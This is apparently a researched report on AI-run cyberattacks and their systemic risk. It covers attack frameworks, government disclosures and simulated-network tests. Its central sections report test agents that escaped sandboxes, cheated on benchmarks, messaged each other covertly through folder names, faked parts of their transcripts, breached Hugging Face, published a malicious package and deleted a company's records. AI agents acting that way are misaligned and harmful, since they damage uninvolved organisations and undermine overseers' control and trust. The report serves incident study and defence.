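In October, a third attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform made for penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a network with its owner's permission. The platform divided the work among 44 agents and covered every stage from reconnaissance to a written report. It tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan, and reported on each in the same format. These tests were not necessarily successful break-ins.

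Logs like these are unusually good evidence because investigators can see what the AI did. More often, they can examine only the victim's machines and must infer from the style of the code or the pace of the attack that an AI was involved.

### The AI Hacking Incidents dataset

In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) introduced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. On 17 November 2026, it contained 289 reports. The dataset classes 197 as attacks in which AI assisted a person, 67 as semi-autonomous, and 25 as attacks that AI ran on its own.

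Each report has a grade for the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI. The 146 "confirmed" cases rest on a statement from the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator, backed by evidence such as recovered prompts or usage records. In the 110 "strong" cases, a credible security company or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the comments in a program. The other 33 are "suspected" because they rest on thin evidence, a single second-hand source or the attacker's own boast. The grade doesn't cover how autonomous the AI was, so even in a confirmed case it may be unclear how much the AI did.

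| Year | Reports | Reports in which AI carried out attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The dataset includes only operations that someone noticed and reported publicly, and it counts each one once, however many victims it had, so these numbers do not measure how often attacks occur. Many victims cannot tell that an attacker used AI, since a phishing message written by a model can look like one written by a person. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that he assumes every attacker now uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, the 197 reports of assistance cover a tiny fraction of the operations in which AI helped attackers.

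The total also depends on a few publishers. Only 57 of the 289 reports come from two or more independent publishers, and a single announcement can add several entries. The definition of a cyberattack is broad too. All five entries for 2023 involve imitated faces or voices, including a fake kidnapping call, and none resembles the break-in at the parcel company.

The rise from 80 reports to 177 could therefore come from closer attention, but the change in what AI did is harder to explain that way. Between 2025 and 2026, reports of AI assisting a person rose by about half, from 67 to 98, while reports of AI carrying out attack work rose sixfold. Publishers may find autonomous attacks more newsworthy, which would exaggerate the difference, but they had the same reason to report them in 2024 and reported none.

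### From supervised campaigns to automatic exploits

In November 2025, Anthropic published the best-known early report of AI carrying out attack work. The company said that a group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators falsely told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

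Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few decisions can matter more than thousands of routine commands, so the percentage is little help in judging how well the attack would have gone without its operators. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic had strong evidence because it could see the accounts' activity directly, but it published no technical traces that other defenders could have used to check its claims or look for the same attackers.

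By September 2026, Google was reporting more automation. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably seeking money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a set of agents there from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of passwords and keys in under six hours, fixing problems and changing network addresses without an operator. However, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*, Google had not yet seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish.

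Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, said that attackers had crossed a significant threshold. Its main example is a system called exploit_agent, which investigators found on an attacker's exposed server. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch repairs. It then drafts an exploit and runs it. The system uses several AI models, including some that run on the attacker's own machines, where no provider can monitor or block their use.

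The server also held stolen data, apparently mainly from French media, entertainment and education websites. The code comments were in Russian, which suggests a Russian-speaking operator but does not identify a group or a state. Google concluded that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time".

Some coverage, such as *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), went further and described an attack with no human at any stage. The Google statements it quotes cover finding and exploiting flaws, which is only part of an intrusion. The same server held separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, so the stolen data alone does not show which break-ins exploit_agent made by itself. The system was labeled a "pilot" in one settings file.

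The system also worked from published patches, so it did not need to find unknown flaws. Its victims were organisations that had not yet installed the patches. Automating the comparison of old and new code mainly gives users less time to update. AI may also be helping attackers exploit unknown flaws. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google had already reported a zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that.

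### Break-ins at infrastructure operators

Later in November, several governments reported AI-run attacks on organisations that had no special connection with AI. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed five attacks with AI agents, the first in the country. Four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption.

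The centre's director, Florian Schütz, gave these figures in a broadcast interview on 26 November. The centre has not named the victims or the tools, and nobody knows who the attackers were, so outsiders have little to check. The four successes in five also can't be used as a success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company is far more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt.

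Italy's national incident response team published similar findings the same week. In cases it had observed, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. It said the attackers used weaknesses including passwords left in published code, badly configured cloud systems and services with no login. Some of the incidents interrupted online services.

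Microsoft gave a much more detailed account of one intrusion, at an unnamed internet service provider. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the attacker began on a Linux server that ran one of the provider's own web applications. About seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, the attacker was searching records containing subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The attacker put web shells on three neighbouring servers within 13 minutes. When the hacked servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attacker built a relay through another internal machine within minutes.

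The evidence that the operator used AI in this case is indirect. The hacked servers communicated with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI control page, so the operator had the tool. Microsoft acknowledges that this does not show how the operator and the AI divided the work.

The attacker's reactions to failure are stronger evidence of AI use than the speed of the attack. After each failed login or connection, the attacker changed the account, port or route to suit the result, and ran several such tasks at once. A skilled team could also do this, but it would need several people working at the same time. Speed alone is weak evidence because an ordinary script could copy a web shell to three similar servers in seconds once someone had found the way in.

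### The spread of ARTEX

The operator in Microsoft's case later replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework in which a language model plans and runs the attack. ARTEX has become the most widespread tool of this kind. It runs on the attacker's own server, so victims won't find the program on their machines. Markovic reports that an FBI alert of 13 November warned that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy, among others.

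ARTEX's developer removed its code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, after security companies had linked the framework to intrusions by state-aligned groups. Other people already had copies, and one of them published an English translation on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, users had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation there. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which advises companies on defending against such frameworks, appeared three weeks after the removal.

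The security company Intezer measured the spread of ARTEX by counting its control pages on the open internet, which are easy to recognise because every version shows the same small icon in the browser. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 pages between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The number of new pages rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

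The removal did not stop the spread, but it may not have caused the growth. News of the attacks was also drawing more attention to ARTEX at the time.

Intezer counted 8,427 network addresses, not attackers, so a control page that moved to a new address counted twice. Many of the pages belong to researchers and professional testers, and half of the pages were reachable for eight days or less. The count also misses operators who hide their control page from the internet, as a careful attacker would. It better indicates how many people have tried the tool than how many use it to attack.

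Other frameworks have spread less. Miessler lists 154 open-source attack harnesses, the software that connects a model to hacking tools and directs its next steps. Published reports link 14 of them to real attacks by 26 groups, and seven to confirmed breaches.

The software harness around a model can matter as much as the model itself. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the American consulting company in which only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished breaking into a live network. When Booz Allen added a cheap harness, the gap between the models closed. A model that fails a test on its own may therefore succeed when an attacker gives it better software.

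### The UK test on a simulated company network

Reports of real attacks rarely state how often the AI failed, what it cost or how much help it had. Tests on simulated networks can measure all of these. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a test called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates a person would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

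The institute then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that this network has stronger security and that its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every completed run, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

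Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The model may not always succeed, but if its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the model did not refuse. No security staff were watching the network or trying to remove the intruder. An error in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended.

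These conditions weaken the result to different degrees. The safeguards matter for people who use the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but they don't protect against an attacker running a capable model on their own machines. The lack of defenders makes the result less applicable to large companies with a security team on duty than to the many small ones with nobody watching at night. It is hard to say how much the extra access helped, but if GPT-5.6 Sol also had it, it cannot explain why that model failed on the same network.

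*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The models still cannot break into every system. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on a benchmark that uses real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, and solved none in the top category.

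### Familiar techniques at higher speed

Almost nothing in these attacks is technically new. Microsoft called the techniques used at the internet provider "largely familiar", and TrendAI wrote that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". A company that had installed its patches, changed its default passwords and required a login for every service would have been safe from much of what these reports describe.

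That is reassuring only for companies that have done these things everywhere. A large company may have thousands of machines and will nearly always have missed something. Human attackers with limited time might never find a forgotten server, while agents can check every machine at once and check again the next day. In *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), the insurance news site Beinsure reports a campaign like this, in which hackers attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached more than 100 companies, in some cases for about $50. If each company had one website on the list, more than nine in ten attempts could have failed and still left a hundred victims.

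The attacks are also noisy. Google says current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of Palo Alto Networks, found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

An attacker's noisy activity helps defenders only if someone responds to the alerts in time. If the internet provider's staff had taken an hour to respond to the first alert, they would have been 47 minutes too late to stop the attacker from reaching the third neighbouring server. The Italian response team adds that each action by an agent can look like normal traffic, so defenders have to notice the pattern across many actions.

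There may also be quieter attacks that nobody has connected with AI. Google found exploit_agent, and TrendAI found its three cases, because the attackers had left their own servers open to the internet. The public record therefore probably overrepresents careless attackers.

Many AI-written exploits do not work. On 21 October, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most were useless and probably came from AI. Such failures limit what unskilled attackers can do, but they matter less to an agent that can test its own exploits. If only one in fifty worked, a person writing one a day would need about ten working weeks to get a working exploit, while an agent that could write and test fifty a day would need about a day.

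The companies' commercial interests are a better reason to doubt their reports. Google, Microsoft, TrendAI, Intezer and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the exploit_agent report alongside its own AI defence product. Anthropic sells Claude, and its report made the model look both dangerous and capable. But these companies have the best view of attacks because they run the models and investigate the break-ins, so ignoring their reports would leave very little evidence.

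The Swiss, Italian and British agencies and the FBI, which have no products to sell, agree with the companies that attackers now use these agents and that the attacks are fast. The agencies have published less detail than the companies, and none has compared AI-run attacks with human ones on similar targets, so it is uncertain how much faster AI makes a skilled attacker.

AI's effect on the cost of attacks may matter more than its effect on their speed. Suppose a break-in at a small company earns a criminal $400 on average. Twenty hours of a skilled person's time at $50 an hour would cost $1,000, making the attack unprofitable, but an agent's run at $168 would make it profitable. Real networks may cost more or less to attack than the simulated one, and an agent will fail at some of them, but a large fall in cost would make many small companies worth attacking for the first time. The Swiss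 victims included small and medium-sized companies.

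## AI-run attacks on AI infrastructure

AI companies are obvious targets for AI-run attacks. Sites like Hugging Face constantly process files from strangers, and gateways like LiteLLM hold keys to the models that agents run on. By the end of November 2026, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI and published password-stealing models. The break-in and the upload happened by accident while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their own models. The password-stealing models were apparently published deliberately.

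### Who ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure, the machines that run its service. The company did not know who was running the agents or which model they used. The agents seemed to be built on software for security research, which a criminal, a state or a careless tester could have used. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker as unidentified.

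The next day, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, with the usual safeguards against misuse switched off. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

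### How the agents escaped from the test

The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. To install packages, they used Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. The sandboxes shared one Artifactory installation, which connected the agents to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a secret text, the flag. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, so it rarely gave up and often looked for ways to cheat. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

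OpenAI had received several warnings. In May, agents in training runs left notes for each other in Artifactory and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

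By 8 July, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory again. They also found a new way to communicate, by creating folders with messages as their names. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

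Artifactory's flaws also put companies other than OpenAI at risk, because they use it too. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for the fixed version list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI.

### From an uploaded dataset to Hugging Face's clusters

On 10 July, an agent found the access tokens of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. The tokens let the agents upload their own datasets. Hugging Face's servers read uploaded datasets automatically, for example to show visitors the first few rows, and the agents exploited this in two ways.

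HDF5, a format for large datasets, lets a file refer to data stored elsewhere. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to a file on Hugging Face's own server. The server returned the file's contents, which included passwords and keys for the company's production systems. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent made a server run a command hidden in a template in a dataset's settings. The template was written in Jinja2, the language of chat templates, and the server processed it without a sandbox.

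The agents then installed a small control program on the servers. It fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. This probably made the traffic harder to notice, because Hugging Face's servers routinely handle datasets. The agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

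By 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken database passwords and dozens of API keys for other companies' services. They had also connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. In one private repository, they changed the code and started an automated build, but the change was never released. If a change like this had been released, the break-in could have become a supply-chain attack on Hugging Face's users. The company checked its packages and public models and found no tampering.

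*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. However, the agents left some of what they took in publicly accessible repositories, where HiddenLayer found Hugging Face's production settings and credentials for several services.

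### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system revealed the break-in by connecting several signals. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

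OpenAI took longer. On 17 July, it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about its own systems. Agents running on another internal model had found a signing key that the earlier agents had stolen, and had used it to become administrators of Artifactory again. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

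OpenAI therefore linked its agents to the intrusion a week after it ended, and only because of an alert about something else. The two companies' accounts largely agree, but they are not independent, because OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, METR concluded instead that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they assumed the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the flag through the intended vulnerability. As METR understands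 it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without the break-in.

METR had better evidence of the agents' aims than Hugging Face, which could see their commands but not their reasoning. Still, some agents may have been looking for answers, since they downloaded a private 731 MB file from a related benchmark called CyberGym. METR's investigators also spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. The transcripts are not completely trustworthy, because the agents being investigated had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of those METR evaluated. OpenAI says no such attempt affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

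Schneier asks why American authorities have not charged OpenAI with computer crime, and compares the case with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. One difference is that Robert Morris released his program on purpose, while nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack. OpenAI is easier to fault for carelessness, because it let the tests continue after the alert in June.

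### Anthropic's test models on the real internet

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models each worked alone and did not have to break out to reach the internet.

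In the incident that affected shared software, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for a flag in a fictional company. According to Sophos, it found a document that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. The model then published a malicious package under that name. The torchtriton attack on PyTorch's users worked in much the same way.

The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It first tried to find money for a phone number so it could register one, then settled for a free disposable address. It published three versions of the package, and 15 real systems installed it, though some may have been automatic scanners rather than developers' machines. One of the 15 leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

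The other three incidents did not involve AI software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the incident, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

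In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that explanation. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but continued attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

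In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet. Another limitation is that Anthropic is assessing its own product, though it has given METR access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

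Fixing the connection would not prevent every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

### An agent that stole its own keys

JFrog's researchers reported a case of apparently malicious use on 24 November. ThreatRoundup explains that a new Hugging Face account had published a fake Llama model that day. The model came with Python code that stole passwords and keys from anyone who loaded the model and allowed it to run its own code. The code saved them in the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so a company that watched for connections to unfamiliar sites might have missed the theft.

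Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it was created. It published that machine's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an ARTEX agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent was using GPT-5.4 through a company that resells access to AI models, and was also running a phishing server.

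Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. It contained no weights, only code that looked for the settings and stored models of a model-serving system. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no data from any victim.

Nobody has identified the person directing the agent, so their intentions have to be inferred from what it built. An authorised security tester would have little reason to offer a password stealer to every visitor to a public website.

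### Stolen access to AI models

Attackers could use stolen provider keys to pay for agents that break into more companies and steal more keys, creating a loop. The incidents so far provide evidence for only part of this loop.

| Link in the loop | Evidence from these incidents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers steal keys to AI models | The malicious LiteLLM packages collected them | Documented |
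| Thieves look for AI access among what they stole | The October LiteLLM attacker tested which models stolen Amazon credentials could reach | Documented in one case |
| AI agents steal credentials and use them to go further | OpenAI's agents did this at Hugging Face, by accident | Documented |
| Stolen AI access runs an attacking agent | JFrog's agent used a reseller, but nothing shows that the reseller's access was stolen | Inferred |
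| That agent steals more AI access, and the loop repeats | None | Inferred |

Criminals also deliberately use agents to steal credentials. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes cases that the security company Check Point investigated.

The loop would grow only if each stolen key led to more than one new usable key on average. Suppose a thief can spend $5,000 with a key before someone blocks it. At $168 a run, as in the British network test, the key would pay for 29 attempted break-ins. If one attempt in ten succeeds and one victim in five has a usable key, the thief gains about 0.6 new keys for each one used, and the loop dies out. If one attempt in five succeeds, the thief gains about 1.2, and the loop grows. Spending limits would therefore help even if they prevented no thefts. With a limit of $1,000, the key would pay for only five attempts,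 and the loop would shrink in both cases.

Attackers may not need stolen keys if the models they can run on their own machines are good enough. The operator of exploit_agent already ran some models this way.

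## How separate intrusions become a systemic risk

Break-ins at many companies are not a systemic failure if each company can recover by itself and its customers can go elsewhere in the meantime. The European Systemic Risk Board is an EU body that looks for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) calls the risk systematic when attackers hit many institutions independently, and systemic when the attacks together impair the financial system itself.

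Separate intrusions can become systemic through shared components and connections between firms. A loss of confidence can also make them systemic, because it can harm even firms that can still operate.

### Shared components, chains of failure and lost confidence

In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw in a free package that Java programs use to log events. An attacker who got crafted text into the log could make the package fetch a program from the attacker's machine and run it. Thousands of products contained the package, often because another package they used depended on it, so many companies had to find out where they had it before they could fix it. Attackers began exploiting the flaw within days. Yet the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in July 2022 that it knew of no significant Log4Shell attack on critical infrastructure. A shared flaw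 can cause many simultaneous failures only if attackers exploit it in many places before the owners fix it.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The software runs in the core of Windows so that it can watch every other program. The update made it look for a 21st value in a list of 20, the kind of memory error common in machine-learning frameworks. The machines had downloaded the update automatically, so they crashed at almost the same time, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The European Systemic Risk Board cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, more than $5 billion.

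Failure can also spread to firms that do not have the faulty component. If a bank's payment system stops, a company waiting for money through that bank may be unable to pay its supplier, and the supplier may be unable to pay wages. When each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and *r* is less than 1, a single initial failure leads to this many in total:

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

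The total is 2 if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the total has no limit, and the failures stop only when someone intervenes or no connected firms are left. The value of *r* depends largely on whether firms can find another way to do business. The board is particularly worried about the systems that process payments and complete trades, because they are hard to replace.

Stolen passwords and keys also let attacks spread from one organization to another. Attackers used credentials stolen through the Trivy scanner to reach LiteLLM and the European Commission's cloud account, although the scanner's maker had no financial tie to either.

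Confidence in a firm can collapse even when all its computers work. A bank might keep 15% of its deposits in cash or in assets it can sell immediately, and lend out the rest. If customers hear that thieves have robbed several similar banks and withdraw 20% of their money, the bank has to sell loans quickly, at a loss. Customers who expect this have a reason to withdraw early, which makes the collapse more likely.

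In one of the board's hypothetical scenarios, this happens slowly. Criminals repeatedly steal from small banks and cryptocurrency firms, and customers move their deposits to larger banks. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which drives more money away. In a more severe scenario, a hostile state disrupts payment systems while spreading false information to increase the panic. The board wrote these scenarios to show how the damage could spread, and does not say how likely they are.

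### The effect of correlation

If 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, the expected number of compromised firms is 10, whether their risks are independent or fully shared. If the risks are independent, the number will usually fall between about 4 and 16, and the chance that all 1,000 are compromised is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. If all the firms depend on a single component and are compromised only when it is, there is a 99% chance that no firm is compromised and a 1% chance that every firm is.

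Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two firms tend to fail together, from 0 for independent risks to 1 for fully shared ones. For *N* firms that each have a probability *p* of compromise, with the same correlation between every pair, the variance of the number of compromised firms is:

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent firms, which is 9.9 in this example. The bracket accounts for the tendency of pairs of firms to fail together. Each firm forms a pair with 999 others, so even a weak tendency has a large effect. With ρ = 0.05, the bracket equals 50.95 and the variance is about 504. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the average and rises from about 3 to about 22.

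A correlation of 0.05 is not extreme. It means that when attackers have compromised one firm, the chance that they have also compromised any particular other firm is about 6% instead of 1%. One pattern that would produce this correlation is about 8 victims a year in 99 years out of 100, and about 231 in the remaining year. If the risks were independent, a year with 231 victims would practically never happen.

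AI can make attacks more frequent without making them more correlated. If AI doubled *p* to 2% and the risks stayed independent, the expected number of victims would double to 20, but the standard deviation would rise only from 3.1 to 4.4. Insurers and repair companies could plan for that increase. A higher ρ leaves the average unchanged but makes the rare bad year much worse, because hundreds of victims then need the same specialists at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) mentions a similar bottleneck in its worst-case scenario, in which software suppliers may be unable to support all their affected clients at once.

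AI could also raise ρ, because agents could use the same exploit within a day against every firm that runs a vulnerable product.

### The race between patches and exploits

The number of firms that a shared flaw can bring down together depends on how many have installed the patch before the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days. The share left unpatched after *t* days is then 2^(−*t*/30). Attackers would find 50% of systems unpatched if they needed 30 days to develop a working exploit, and about 98% if they needed one day.

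| Time for owners to patch half of the remaining systems | Unpatched if the exploit takes 30 days | Unpatched if it takes 7 days | Unpatched if it takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 7 days | 5% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 day | almost 0% | 0.8% | 50% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so if attackers become 30 times faster, owners must also become 30 times faster to be no worse off.

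An increase from 50% to 98% nearly doubles the number of exposed systems and also changes who is exposed. A bank that installs every patch within a week is safe if attackers need a month to develop an exploit. If they need only a day, the bank is as exposed as a careless one, and so are the well-run suppliers that other firms depend on. Faster exploit development can therefore make failures more correlated as well as more numerous.

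Real patching is less regular than this formula. When CISA gave American agencies three days to fix the browser flaw in Ray, the patch was already about nine months old. With a 30-day half-life, only 0.2% of installations would still have been vulnerable by then, so such a short deadline would have had little purpose. Some owners probably patch within days, and others never do.

According to the European Systemic Risk Board (2026), AI models can now turn a flaw into a working exploit in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks. Software makers often have 90 days to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the flaw, but attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, as exploit_agent did.

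A case from February 2026 shows how quickly attackers can exploit a published flaw. Hacktron, an AI agent for security research, found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more did so within seven. At the 30-day rate in the table, 91% of systems would still have been unpatched after four days. The discovery was meant to help defenders, and it did help those who installed the patch immediately.

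Patching faster is also risky, because an untested update can stop a working system. If one update in 500 causes an outage, a bank that installs 50 a year can expect one outage every ten years. If it installs 500 a year, it can expect one every year, even if nobody attacks it. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee in July that the growing load of patches could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use of AI.

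There is good evidence that the work of fixing vulnerabilities is growing. According to the Bank of England, the security company Palo Alto Networks disclosed 26 CVEs in its own products in May 2026, compared with fewer than five in a usual month, and AI models had found most of the underlying problems. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Microsoft released a record number of patches that month. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them to the maintainers of 281 projects. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and test it, and many of these projects depend on a few volunteers.

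### Google's figures for 2026

The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, compares disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main figures. New CVEs rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

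| Google's count | 2025, whole year | 2026, January to August |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 127 (10.6 a month) | 141 (17.6 a month) |
| Exploited vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk | 28 (2.3 a month) | 75 (9.4 a month) |
| Zero-days | about 8 a month | about 11 a month |

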